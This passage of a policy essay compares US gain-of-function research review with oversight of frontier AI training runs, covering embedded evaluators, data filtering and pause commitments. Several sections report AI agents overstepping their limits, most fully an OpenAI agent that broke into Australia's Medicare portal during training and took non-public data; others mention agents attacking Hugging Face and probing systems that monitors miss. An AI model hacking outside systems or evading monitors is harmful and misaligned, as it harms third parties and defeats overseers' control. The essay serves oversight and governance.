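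The companies reasonably worry about trade secrets, since an evaluator might later work for a rival. But a training detail can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a danger, and an approval right lets the company settle that conflict in its own favor.

Anthropic has since begun to carry out its promise. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It considers independence essential and says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

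Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic will pay it directly for its evaluation work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but a reviewer should probably give more weight to METR's findings than to Accenture's.

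OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. OpenAI describes the arrangement as a first phase, so later agreements could close the gap.

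Evaluators need more than access to make these assessments useful to someone reviewing a training plan. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo has an interest here because it does this work itself, but the method is good for reviewers. If a plan includes the claim that monitors will record every action by every agent, an evaluator can try to produce an action that the monitors miss.

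### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent broke into a government website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent in internal training and evaluation and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then found a way into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public information.

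The dates below come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
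| 15 September | The agency confirms the fault and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. But the case went badly as a test of rapid response.

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the breach, which it found in a retrospective review that it began after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It had also been slow to notice that attack, according to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

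The next delay is harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew. It waited at least 29 days before telling Services Australia, whereas the 2026 pathogen policy gives an investigator 24 hours to report research that may have become DGOF. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Early notices can cause false alarms, and OpenAI had a great many incidents to examine. But only Services Australia could repair the portal, and someone else could have exploited the fault before the agency knew about it.

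OpenAI also sent its notice to an address meant for tips from the public. According to KBC, Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. The government then added to the delay, as nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours. The portal stayed online for more than five days after OpenAI sent the email. A response plan should therefore include a way to reach someone at the affected organization who can act at once, and a second contact in case the first doesn't reply.

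The evidence on OpenAI's commitment is mixed. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it. OpenAI reported it anyway, with some harm to its reputation, and a reviewer should count that kind of choice in a developer's favor. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the unauthorized access and its handling of the response.

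The company also described corrective action at the hearing. It now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorized contact with the internet, and it notifies affected organizations before it fully understands an incident. Kwon said this had allowed it to alert the state government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is a great improvement, but the new precautions had still not stopped agents from getting into government systems.

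The tabled documents also show why public incident records may be incomplete. The agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. A victim may have good reasons to ask for this, such as needing time to fix the fault. But a reviewer who relies on public disclosures could miss incidents that both sides kept quiet, so the developer should have to give the reviewer a confidential list of incidents.

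Australia may eventually require some of this by law. On 10 November, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists six duties the government is considering for AI companies, including safety controls at every stage of development, prompt notice of incidents and independent assessment of models. These duties are close to a competence criterion for developers. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* describes immediate reporting as mandatory, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review only recommends that officials consider a reporting rule and sets no start date.

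### Do track records just favor incumbents?

Institutions that have done the work before can more easily meet a criterion that requires "demonstrated" competence. In AI, this could protect the few companies that already train frontier models from new competitors, including more careful ones. A developer's record may also be a poor guide to its next training run, because the developer might have contained every earlier model only because none was good enough at hacking to escape.

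The second point holds for barriers, but less so for how an organization behaves when a barrier fails. The Medicare breach was a new kind of cyber incident, as OpenAI said, but the mistakes that followed were familiar: slow detection, waiting for complete information, and a message sent to the wrong inbox. A reviewer who had seen a company make these mistakes once could reasonably ask about them before its next training run, whatever the new model could do.

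Newcomers can show competence without a long history. They can hire people who have managed similar systems, invite outsiders to attack their sandbox, and begin with a smaller run. They would still be at a disadvantage, which a reviewer could reduce by accepting a good drill in place of years of records.

The developer of the imagined run could hold such a drill before week one. Without warning its staff on duty, it would have the base model stage a break-in at a mock outside company at three on a Sunday morning. An outside evaluator would time how long the staff took to notice, stop the agents and reach the right person at the mock company. The reviewer could set limits in advance, for example one hour to stop the agents and 24 hours to notify the company, and delay the run if the developer missed them.

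A drill can't show whether managers would stop a real run in week ten, with most of the computing budget used and a competitor about to release its model. The reviewer has to rely on what the developer did the last time safety conflicted with its commercial goals, or seek limits on the managers' discretion. The developer could give the person on call written authority to stop training, and let an embedded evaluator report any decision to overrule that person, without needing the developer's approval to report it. If the developer refused both, the reviewer would have some reason to doubt its commitment before training began.

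## Showing that no safer alternative exists

Even a well-run laboratory has no good reason to do a dangerous experiment if a safer one would work as well. Under the fourth criterion, HHS would fund a proposal only if there were "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods to address the same question" at less risk.

An alternative method could block a proposal only if it was feasible, worked equally well, answered the same question and carried less risk, so each added condition made it easier for the proposal to pass. HHS's earlier rules for H5N1 and H7N9 bird flu, which Lipsitch and Galvani quote, did not require the alternative to be "equally efficacious". A safer method that gave a rougher answer could arguably have stopped an experiment under those rules, but it could not under the 2017 wording.

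Whether an alternative is "feasible" depends on who would do the work. A laboratory that specializes in animal infections may be unable to build computer models of proteins, but another laboratory could. HHS reviewed one application at a time, so reviewers could easily overlook an alternative that needed a different team.

The phrase "equally efficacious" is hard to apply when each method has different strengths. Scientists can test far more variants with isolated proteins than with infected animals, but they can't learn how a whole virus behaves from a protein alone.

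"Less risk" is also ambiguous because a method can reduce one risk and leave another unchanged. For example, a computer simulation of a virus can't infect anyone, but someone might still misuse the published result.

### How a narrow question removes the alternatives

The phrase "the same question" is the most troublesome part of the criterion. In *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Evans argued that changing an experiment's method usually changes its question too, so the criterion would exclude almost nothing.

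An applicant can word the research question so narrowly that only the proposed experiment can answer it. If the question is which genetic changes would let one particular strain of bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, the only sure way to find out is to make the virus and test it in ferrets. If the question is which bird flu viruses in nature are closest to spreading between people, scientists can compare natural samples, study isolated proteins or run simulations. If the question is how to lose fewer lives in the next flu pandemic, building a better vaccine factory is also an alternative.

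Evans found some exceptions. For example, scientists can find out whether a viral protein attaches to human cells using a weakened virus or the protein alone. But he thought such cases were rare and unlike the experiments that had started the controversy.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had been less strict in 2016. It wanted reviewers to consider methods that might provide "the same or very similar information", and it wanted those methods critically examined before the government funded the riskier work. Evans noted that "similar" is unclear until the applicant explains what the information is for. An exact list of changes in one strain and a rough guide to many strains are similar if the purpose is to understand flu in general, but quite different if a surveillance team plans to search for those exact changes.

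HHS found that neither of its 2018 projects had a qualifying alternative. If Evans is right, that finding is weak evidence that no safer research would have brought the same benefits.

### What the safer methods can show

The main safer methods, most of which Lipsitch and Galvani discuss, differ in what scientists can learn from them.

| Method | What scientists can learn | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
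| Weakened viruses, or viruses that cannot multiply | How a change affects one part of an infection | The full virus may behave differently |
| Loss-of-function studies, which remove a trait | Whether the virus needs that trait | A trait may be necessary for spread without being enough for it |
| Seasonal flu strains, to which many people have some immunity | What helps a virus that already spreads between people | The findings may not apply to bird flu |
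| Surveillance data | How strains from people differ from strains in birds | The data cover only viruses that exist and that someone has sampled |
| Computation | Which of many variants deserve a closer look | Someone has to check the predictions in a laboratory |

Lipsitch and Galvani argued that these methods were more informative as well as safer. The effect of a genetic change depends on the rest of the virus, and when scientists put changes from the H5N1 experiments into more recent natural strains, an important effect disappeared. Exact results from one laboratory strain may therefore be a poor guide to the next natural strain. The safer methods are also usually cheaper, so scientists can examine many more strains.

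Defenders of the experiments valued proof more highly. Evans reports that Casadevall and colleagues argued in 2014 that other methods can suggest that a virus might gain the ability to spread between people, but only a gain-of-function experiment can show that it is possible. Lipsitch and Galvani accepted that scientists will eventually need to study whole viruses, because spread is a property of the whole virus. But they thought scientists could learn a good deal from how existing seasonal strains came to spread between people. They also pointed out that ferrets are an imperfect model for people, so proof in ferrets leaves some doubt about human spread.

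The defenders are probably right about proof, but people who make vaccines or monitor outbreaks can often do their work without it. In a count Evans cites from Gryphon's 2016 risk-benefit study, experiments that create enhanced pathogens were uniquely useful for only 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals for influenza, and 3 of 13 for the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The count gives every goal equal weight, so it doesn't show how much of the total benefit scientists could get more safely. It does suggest that reviewers should ask about alternatives for each goal separately.

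For example, faster sequencing might have improved bird flu surveillance more than a longer list of worrying mutations. Between 2008 and 2013, countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of highly pathogenic bird flu, almost all of them H5N1. In that period, the main US database received about 1,400 complete or partial H5N1 sequences from birds, and most were more than eight months old by the time the public could see them. But faster sequencing doesn't answer the same scientific question as a ferret experiment, so reviewers who read the criterion literally would not have to consider it.

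In other cases the riskier method may be necessary. During the funding pause, the government let some MERS studies continue because scientists needed an animal model of the disease. Evans thought this work might have no good substitute. He contrasted it with a study that made a bird flu virus spread between mammals, although nobody had recorded that virus in mammals.

### Comparing methods that are not equal

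Evans proposed that reviewers compare the proposed experiment with a range of others that serve the same purpose, even if none is equivalent to it. He illustrated this with invented numbers. One experiment has a 90 percent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 10 million people, and a 0.01 percent chance of starting a pandemic that kills 1 billion. Its expected benefit is 9 million lives saved minus 100,000 lost, or 8.9 million. A second experiment has the same chances of success and disaster, but the vaccine would save 9.9 million people and the pandemic would kill 10 million. Its expected benefit is slightly higher, at 8.909 million.

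The second experiment is better by 9,000 lives overall. But its vaccine saves fewer people, so it isn't "equally efficacious", and HHS's fourth criterion would not rule out the first experiment. The first experiment could also meet the third criterion, because its expected benefits greatly exceed its risks. HHS could therefore have funded the worse experiment.

The result depends heavily on the chance of a pandemic. If that chance is below about 0.009 percent, the first experiment is better. At 0.1 percent, the top of the range that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated for a year of such work, the second, safer experiment is better by 900,000 expected lives. At Fouchier's one in 33 billion, choosing the safer experiment would give up 90,000 expected lives for almost no reduction in risk. So reviewers who compare methods still face the dispute over probabilities, but they can see how much depends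 on it.

Evans rejected the objection that officials should not tell scientists which questions to ask. He argued that funders already do this whenever they choose priorities, and that societies accept limits on scientific freedom when research endangers other people. He also suggested that the government pay for comparisons of common types of experiment, so that reviewers would build up something like case law. This would also help because applicants have little reason to search hard for a safer method whose existence would make their applications fail.

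The U.S. Government's 2026 policy has no criterion about safer alternatives. Its ban reduces the incentive to phrase a research question narrowly, because the ban makes no exception for a dangerous experiment that is the only way to answer the question. But for research that the new review body may approve, nobody has to ask whether a safer method exists unless the body adds that requirement to its own criteria.

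### What "the same question" means for a product

The plan for the imagined twelve-week run may not contain a research question, so a reviewer has to decide what to use instead.

| Reading | How the developer might put it | Alternatives to the run |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific question | Does this training method keep working for twelve weeks at this scale? | Shorter or smaller runs, unless the question specifies the full scale |
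| A user need | How can our customers repair faults in their business software faster? | An existing model, better tools for it, a narrower model, or conventional software |
| A competitive position | How can we offer a more capable model than our rivals? | Almost none, because a weaker model fails by definition |

The scientific reading is closest to HHS's wording, but it suits few commercial runs. It also has the weakness Evans identified. A developer can include the exact scale of the run in the research question, just as a virologist can include the exact strain, and then only the full run will answer it.

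The criterion becomes useless if the reviewer accepts a competitive position as the purpose of a training run. HHS would very likely have rejected "to publish before a rival laboratory" as a research question. Competition may still affect the run's risks and benefits, and the reviewer can consider it when assessing those.

The user-need reading leaves the most alternatives to compare, but people use general-purpose models for things nobody listed in advance, so any list of needs will undervalue the new model. A developer could correct much of this with records of what customers do with its current models. It could then claim unforeseen uses as a separate benefit of uncertain size, much as a virologist might claim that basic knowledge will prove useful later. The developer should describe the need without presupposing the new model, since "customers need a model that can work unsupervised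 for a week" leaves few alternatives to compare.

### Existing, smaller and narrower models

An existing model is the easiest alternative to assess. Before week one of the training run, the developer can test the base model, its own current product and a competitor's product on the same sample of customers' tasks. Each should have good tools and clear instructions, because a poorly equipped model would make the new run look more necessary than it is.

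A smaller model is not necessarily safer. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model with 70 billion parameters that outperformed an older one with 280 billion, because they used much more data. A reviewer should therefore compare the models' capabilities rather than their sizes.

A narrower model can be much safer when the need is narrow. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is very useful to biologists and can't operate a computer or write a convincing email. But limiting the imagined developer's model to software would not remove the most important danger, because skill at repairing software faults carries over to exploiting them.

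The developer could also leave some tools or practice tasks out of the training, such as tasks that involve attacking networks, while keeping those that involve repairing code. There seems to be little published evidence on how much useful ability the model would lose, or how much hacking skill it would still pick up from ordinary programming. The developer could get some evidence from two short pilot runs on the same base model, one with the network tasks and one without. Testing both models on customers' tasks and on staged break-ins would give a reviewer an early measure of the lost ability and the gain in safety.

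### Filtering hazardous material from the training data

For biological knowledge, researchers have measured an alternative more directly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, one with unfiltered data and the others with hazardous biology filtered out.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for a list of suspect terms, and more than 90 percent of documents passed because they contained fewer than two of them. A small language model then classified the rest as hazardous material or ordinary biology. The researchers estimated that filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

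They also tried a cruder filter that skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word search caught. It removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the second stage only in the final phase, where it removed 4.96 percent of the documents.

The researchers measured the effect with a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that serves as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A model can score 46 percent without knowing the subject by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. In a harder version of the test, where a model had to assess each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge, reading and common sense.

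It was also hard to put the knowledge back into the filtered models. After O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on about 300 million tokens of hazard-related text, they still had less of that knowledge than the unfiltered model. Safeguards added after training failed within a tenth of that amount. The researchers acknowledged that 300 million tokens is not very much training in absolute terms. They thought an attacker's main difficulty might be obtaining good data, not computing power.

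The filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone supplied it with the question. This is the most important limit for a model that uses tools, because it might find what the filter removed by searching the web. The researchers replied that a person with the same search tool could find the material without the model, so the model might add little. That is less reassuring if the model can combine many sources and explain them to a novice.

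O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. Their models were text-only, were not trained to follow instructions, and were weaker than other open models of their size. A good score on multiple-choice questions also does not establish the ability to do laboratory work.

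### Later evidence, and the cost in capability

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) later tested a more precise filter, which removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Filtering became more effective as training compute increased. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model was about as good at the unwanted subject as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute.

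In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by training models to do badly on the unwanted subject while they learned everything else from filtered data. They used medical papers as the unwanted subject. At 1 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took more than 20 times as much text as with filtering alone. There was a tradeoff between this resistance and performance on the text they wanted the model to learn, but it became more favorable in larger models.

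*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resist tampering solely because they lack the removed information. A reviewer should therefore ask for tests of the filtered model itself rather than accept a list of deleted documents as proof that it is safe.

All of these models are far smaller than frontier models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists several open questions, including whether larger models need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each example, and whether removing one subject damages ability in another. It also notes that developers often don't publish how much data they filtered, which makes their results hard to compare.

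Filtering out hazardous documents might weaken models more as developers run short of data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that with enough computing and limited data, developers can do best with no filter at all, because large models learn something even from poor material. The paper studied filters for low-quality text, not hazardous text. If the same is true of hazardous documents, O'Brien and colleagues' finding of no measurable loss may not hold for frontier models. A loss of virology knowledge would also affect vaccine researchers much more than lawyers, who might never notice it.

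O'Brien and colleagues suggest a remedy for that when the developer keeps control of the weights. The developer could train a filtered model and put the missing material in a separate library, which the model would consult only for approved users. This would rely on the filtered model's ability to use information supplied to it, which is otherwise a weakness. A reviewer would have to treat the library as another thing to protect from theft.

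### "No weaker model is equally efficacious"

A developer can object that each of these alternatives is worse in some way, and that it would not pay for a new run if an existing model were as good. This objection succeeds under HHS's wording, because any measurable loss of ability would rule an alternative out, and a developer can nearly always find a test on which the model from the larger run scores higher.

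Evans's answer for virology also works here. Without claiming that the safer options are just as good, a reviewer can require the developer to compare the options and explain why the riskiest one's extra benefit is worth the extra risk. The developer might well succeed. For example, if the full run would help hospitals repair their software and the alternative would not, that benefit could justify a small increase in risk.

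The developer would still choose which alternatives to present, and could choose poor ones. To prevent this, the reviewer could name one alternative, or ask an outside evaluator to design the strongest safer plan that meets the same need. The developer's engineers know best what is practical, so they should be able to respond to that plan with evidence before the reviewer decides.

### The comparison for the imagined run

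Suppose that the base model, with good tools, completes 60 of 100 sample repair tasks from customers, and that the developer forecasts 80 after the full twelve weeks, or 77 if it leaves out the tasks that involve attacking networks. The reduced plan would bring 17 of the 20 extra repairs. If the pilot runs also showed a much smaller increase in successful break-ins under the reduced plan, the developer would have to explain why the last three repairs justified the larger increase.

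A gap of three tasks could easily be a forecasting error. The reviewer could approve the reduced plan for the first four weeks and reconsider the missing tasks once the developer has results. This order is useful because adding tasks later is much easier than removing a skill the model has already learned.

The alternative to staff use in week eight is even simpler, since employees could keep using an older model for another four weeks. The developer would lose some productivity, which it could estimate from its records of how staff use its current models. If it wants the early checkpoint mainly to find faults before release, a small test group on isolated computers might find most of them.

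HHS's literal wording would achieve little for AI training plans, because a developer could define the research question as building this particular model. If the criterion refers to a user need instead of a research question, and requires a comparison with alternatives instead of asking whether any is equally effective, a reviewer can ask about alternatives before the training run, get at least some measured evidence, and change the plan in response.

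However, the review would come too late for one alternative, filtering the pretraining data, because the developer has already pretrained its base model. It can still filter any text it adds during the twelve weeks, but to remove hazardous knowledge as O'Brien and colleagues did, it would have to repeat the pretraining. No developer would call that feasible, and a reviewer might reluctantly agree. Filtering would be a real option only if the developer submitted a plan before pretraining began, when the filter would add little to the cost.

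## Merit review, ethics and conditions attached to funding

The eight criteria that HHS set included scientific soundness (the first), the type of funding (the seventh) and ethics (the eighth). Soundness is a separate question from whether a safer alternative exists, since an experiment with no safer alternative can still be badly designed. In all three criteria, HHS assumed ordinary public science, in which a government agency pays for research and sets the terms.

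### Why merit review came first

Merit review came before any weighing of risks because a flawed study has little or no benefit to set against its risk. For example, a laboratory that tests an enhanced virus on so few animals that any difference could be chance takes on the full danger of making the virus and learns almost nothing.

NIH reviews an application's merit twice. Scientists, most of them from outside the government, first judge its technical quality. An advisory council then considers that quality again, along with the application's relevance to the institute's priorities.

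Merit review can also lead to conditions on funding. In 2014, reviewers raised concerns about a proposal by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance to study bat coronaviruses. NIAID funded it but barred any research on people until NIH was satisfied, according to *National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards* (2023), an HHS Office of Inspector General audit of three NIH awards.

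A scientifically sound experiment can answer its question, but the answer may not be worth the danger. Peer reviewers often work in the applicant's field and may share the applicant's view that its questions are important. HHS therefore treated soundness as a prerequisite and left the other judgments to a broader group.

### Six values without a ranking

HHS named six values for reviewers to consider under the ethics criterion, but didn't present the list as complete. It also didn't define the values, so this table uses their usual meanings in research ethics. The last column suggests what an applicant might have supplied.

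| Value | Usual meaning | Possible evidence in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | Avoid causing harm | Experiments that the applicant dropped because of what an accident could do |
| Beneficence | Do good for others | A vaccine program or health agency that has asked for the results |
| Justice | Share benefits and burdens fairly | An agreement to share results with the countries that supplied virus samples |
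| Respect for persons | Let people decide about risks to themselves | Consent from laboratory staff, and notice to people living nearby |
| Scientific freedom | Let scientists choose questions and share answers | A reason for each limit on the work or its publication |
| Responsible stewardship | Take care of money, materials and public trust | A named person who stays responsible for the virus after the grant ends |

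Non-maleficence and beneficence largely repeat the risk-benefit analysis. Respect for persons probably adds the most, because the population of a city can't consent to a risk the way a technician can. The nearest substitute for consent is to tell the public and let accountable officials decide, which was difficult when HHS kept its reviews confidential.

Scientific freedom often conflicts with the other values on HHS's list. HHS did not rank the values, so two reviewers could cite the list to support opposite conclusions.

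A document can show that an ethical concern changed the experiment, though it can't prove that the applicant is sincere. A reviewer should give evidence of such a change much more weight than a page of principles.

### How an award turned promises into terms

The funding criterion was the most practical of the three. HHS wanted funding that let the government and the institution oversee all aspects of the research until it ended. A one-time payment with no reporting duties would not meet this criterion. An ordinary grant leaves most daily decisions to the scientist, while under a cooperative agreement the agency's staff are substantially involved in the project.

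NIH usually commits money for several years but issues a new notice of award each year. At each renewal, it can change the terms or withhold the next year's money. HHS officials told GAO that the National Security Council had determined, while the government was drafting the 2017 guidance, that only the funding agency could attach conditions to an award. The department's review group could therefore only advise.

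It is easier to attach a condition to funding than to check that grantees meet it. GAO found that NIH refers grantees to biosafety standards but doesn't monitor whether they comply, and relies on CDC to enforce the rules for listed pathogens.

### The EcoHealth stop condition

The best-documented stop condition comes from EcoHealth's 2014 grant, part of which went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIAID never sent the project for department-level review. In May 2016, during the funding pause, NIAID staff read a progress report and asked whether the pause covered some of the planned experiments.

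EcoHealth replied that the modified viruses were highly unlikely to be able to cause disease, and offered to stop work on any virus that grew faster than certain limits. In July 2016 NIAID decided that the pause did not apply and made the offer a condition of funding. If a virus exceeded the limits, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with it immediately and send NIAID the data.

NIAID reassessed the project in 2018 under the new P3CO framework and again decided that the framework did not cover it. The terms for the grant's fifth year set the threshold at growth more than one log above that of the natural strain, or more than ten times as much. If a virus exceeded that, EcoHealth had to notify NIAID immediately, and further work might need P3CO review. NIH officials told GAO that they chose growth as an indicator because they lacked data on how harmful or transmissible these new viruses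 were. Exceeding the threshold called for closer scrutiny but did not prove that a virus was dangerous.

EcoHealth's report on the fifth year was due by the end of September 2019, but NIH did not receive it until 3 August 2021. Under HHS policy, NIH should have followed up within 30 days, but it waited almost two years. From the report, NIH concluded that a virus in the Wuhan laboratory had passed the threshold and that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately. NIH does not believe that the experiment was connected to the virus that causes COVID-19. When NIH then asked for the original laboratory records, EcoHealth forwarded the request to the Wuhan institute, which did not supply them.

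EcoHealth disputes most of this. It says it uploaded the report in July 2019, that NIH's system then locked it out because the grant had just been renewed, and that NIH staff did not answer its questions. It also says it had described the same experiment in its fourth-year report in April 2018, and that NIH raised no concern.

EcoHealth argues that the laboratory counted copies of the virus's genetic material, which can come from dead or incomplete viruses, and did not measure infectious virus. The experiment used few mice, nobody repeated it, and the difference had disappeared by the end. If EcoHealth is right, the experiment was too weak to settle whether the virus was more dangerous, a kind of problem merit review is meant to prevent.

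The auditors found no evidence of the lockout. NIH could not establish whether the two reports described the same experiment, and the auditors did not judge the science or whether NIAID should have referred the project to HHS. They agreed with NIH that a routine progress report is not immediate notification, but faulted the agency for never explaining how, or how quickly, EcoHealth was to give such notification. NIH accepted a recommendation to define the phrase and expected to do so within 90 days. The HHS Office of Inspector General lists this recommendation as the only one of the audit's 15 still open.

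NIAID would have avoided much of the argument if the condition had specified the laboratory test as well as the threshold, and given a deadline in hours. A harder problem was that NIAID depended on EcoHealth to report a breach, and EcoHealth depended on a laboratory in another country with which NIH had no direct relationship.

In 2022 NIH tightened its terms, requiring progress reports twice a year and inspections every six months of the laboratories that EcoHealth paid. HHS suspended EcoHealth's federal funding in May 2024, and in January 2025 it barred the organization from receiving any for five years. That severe penalty came more than five years after the disputed report was due, far too late to stop an experiment.

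### Penalties in the 2026 policy

The U.S. Government now wants every federal life-sciences award to include penalties. Funding and up to five years of eligibility can be lost if someone makes a false statement, if an institution breaks the rules on oversight or reporting, or if an investigator fails to recognize and report an unexpected DGOF result. An argument like EcoHealth's about how to interpret the data would be a weaker excuse under this policy, because an investigator must stop and report when the work "may" meet the definition.

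Recipients must also confirm that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The word comes from the False Claims Act. Under that act, someone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A private person, often an employee, can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. This could matter much in a laboratory, where a technician may see a violation that no funder would find.

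The confirmation doesn't guarantee that the government would win. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a requirement is not material merely because the government labels it a condition of payment. A court would also consider whether officials had kept paying other institutions they knew were breaking the same rule.

### Research without federal money

All of these penalties depend on federal funding. GAO found that HHS oversees privately funded work on enhanced pathogens only if the pathogens are on the select agent list. OSTP officials said they aimed the 2017 guidance at federally funded research because they understood that federal money supported most of this work. But neither they nor National Security Council officials could tell GAO how much was privately funded. The advisory board had recommended in 2016 that the government find ways to oversee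 such research regardless of who funded it.

The 2026 policy partly covers research done without federal money. An institution that receives federal life-sciences money must report each year on any DGOF or potential DGOF research it carries out with other funds. The policy only encourages institutions with no federal money to adopt similar oversight, with a warning that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for federal funding later. A company that never plans to apply for a federal grant has little reason to worry about that warning.

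The government can impose rules on research it doesn't fund. In 2021, an institution voluntarily told CDC about planned research that could enhance the COVID-19 virus. This disclosure allowed CDC to add certain laboratory-made hybrids of the COVID-19 virus and the original SARS virus to the select agent list.

### What a training plan lacks

A frontier developer normally pays for training with private money, so no public agency can withhold the next payment. It also doesn't need independent scientists to approve its plan before training starts. Its own researchers examine the plan, and its investors consider whether the product will sell.

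Independent merit review would help most in judging whether the safety tests in the plan can find a problem, because customers can't judge that themselves. A developer might reasonably reply that customers are better judges of a product's usefulness than a panel of professors.

Suppose the imagined developer promises to stop training if a checkpoint succeeds in more than 5 percent of staged break-ins, and plans 20 attempts. Even if all 20 fail, the true success rate could be as high as 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The developer would need 59 failures in a row to rule out a rate above 5 percent. A statistician could see in a few minutes that 20 attempts are too few, before anyone had spent money on training.

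Developers will worry about showing a training plan to reviewers who might work for a competitor. NIH has the same problem, since the scientists best able to judge an application often compete with the applicant. It handles this with confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules. Reviewers of a training plan might need to see only the test design, not the full recipe.

The ethics questions also make sense for AI. A developer could state which training tasks it dropped because of possible harm, and how it would protect outsiders whose websites its agents might reach. Like a laboratory's neighbors, those outsiders cannot consent. A company that keeps its methods secret has a weaker claim to scientific freedom than a university group that publishes. A reviewer could act on specific answers, for instance by restricting a task, but a general statement of values would be as uninformative as it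 is in virology.

### Developers' promises to pause

The closest developers have come to writing a stop condition for themselves is a promise to pause. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to apply the matching safeguards. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in the company, and did not need any outsider's agreement.

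In February 2026 Anthropic exempted itself from having to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. A condition is most useful when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic weakened this one as competition made it harder to keep. EcoHealth could not have rewritten the conditions of its award this way.

OpenAI has shown that a developer can stop training when it wants to. On 18 August 2026, it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that a broader pause, which followed an agent's query to an outside chatbot on 20 September, would end only when OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards.

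These pauses must have been costly, and they count in OpenAI's favor. They also weaken the claim that a frontier run can't be interrupted. But OpenAI decided when to stop, what to exempt and what would be enough to restart. The September incident happened only 23 days after the largest run resumed. That is a good reason to have someone else check the decision to restart, though it doesn't show that OpenAI restarted too early, since better monitoring may be why it caught the agent.

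### Can anyone enforce a training plan?

A skeptic can object that a reviewer with no grant to withhold cannot enforce a training plan. The developer could submit an excellent plan, start training, and abandon its promises in week ten, and the reviewer would have only a record of them.

A grant is only one way to make a written promise binding. A law can require a company to keep the promise, a contract can give another party the right to enforce it, and a court can use it as evidence after an accident. Some of these take effect much earlier than others.

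The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, including those from development. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for giving it false information.

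Article 93 of the EU AI Act is the closest equivalent to a grant condition. If a developer offers measures against a serious risk during talks with the Commission, the Commission can make the offer binding. NIAID did much the same in 2016 when it made EcoHealth's offer a condition of its grant. However, the Commission doesn't approve training plans, so it could affect a training run only if it learned of the risk and opened talks early enough. Its threat to withdraw a model from the market also gives it less leverage if the developer hasn't yet released the model in Europe.

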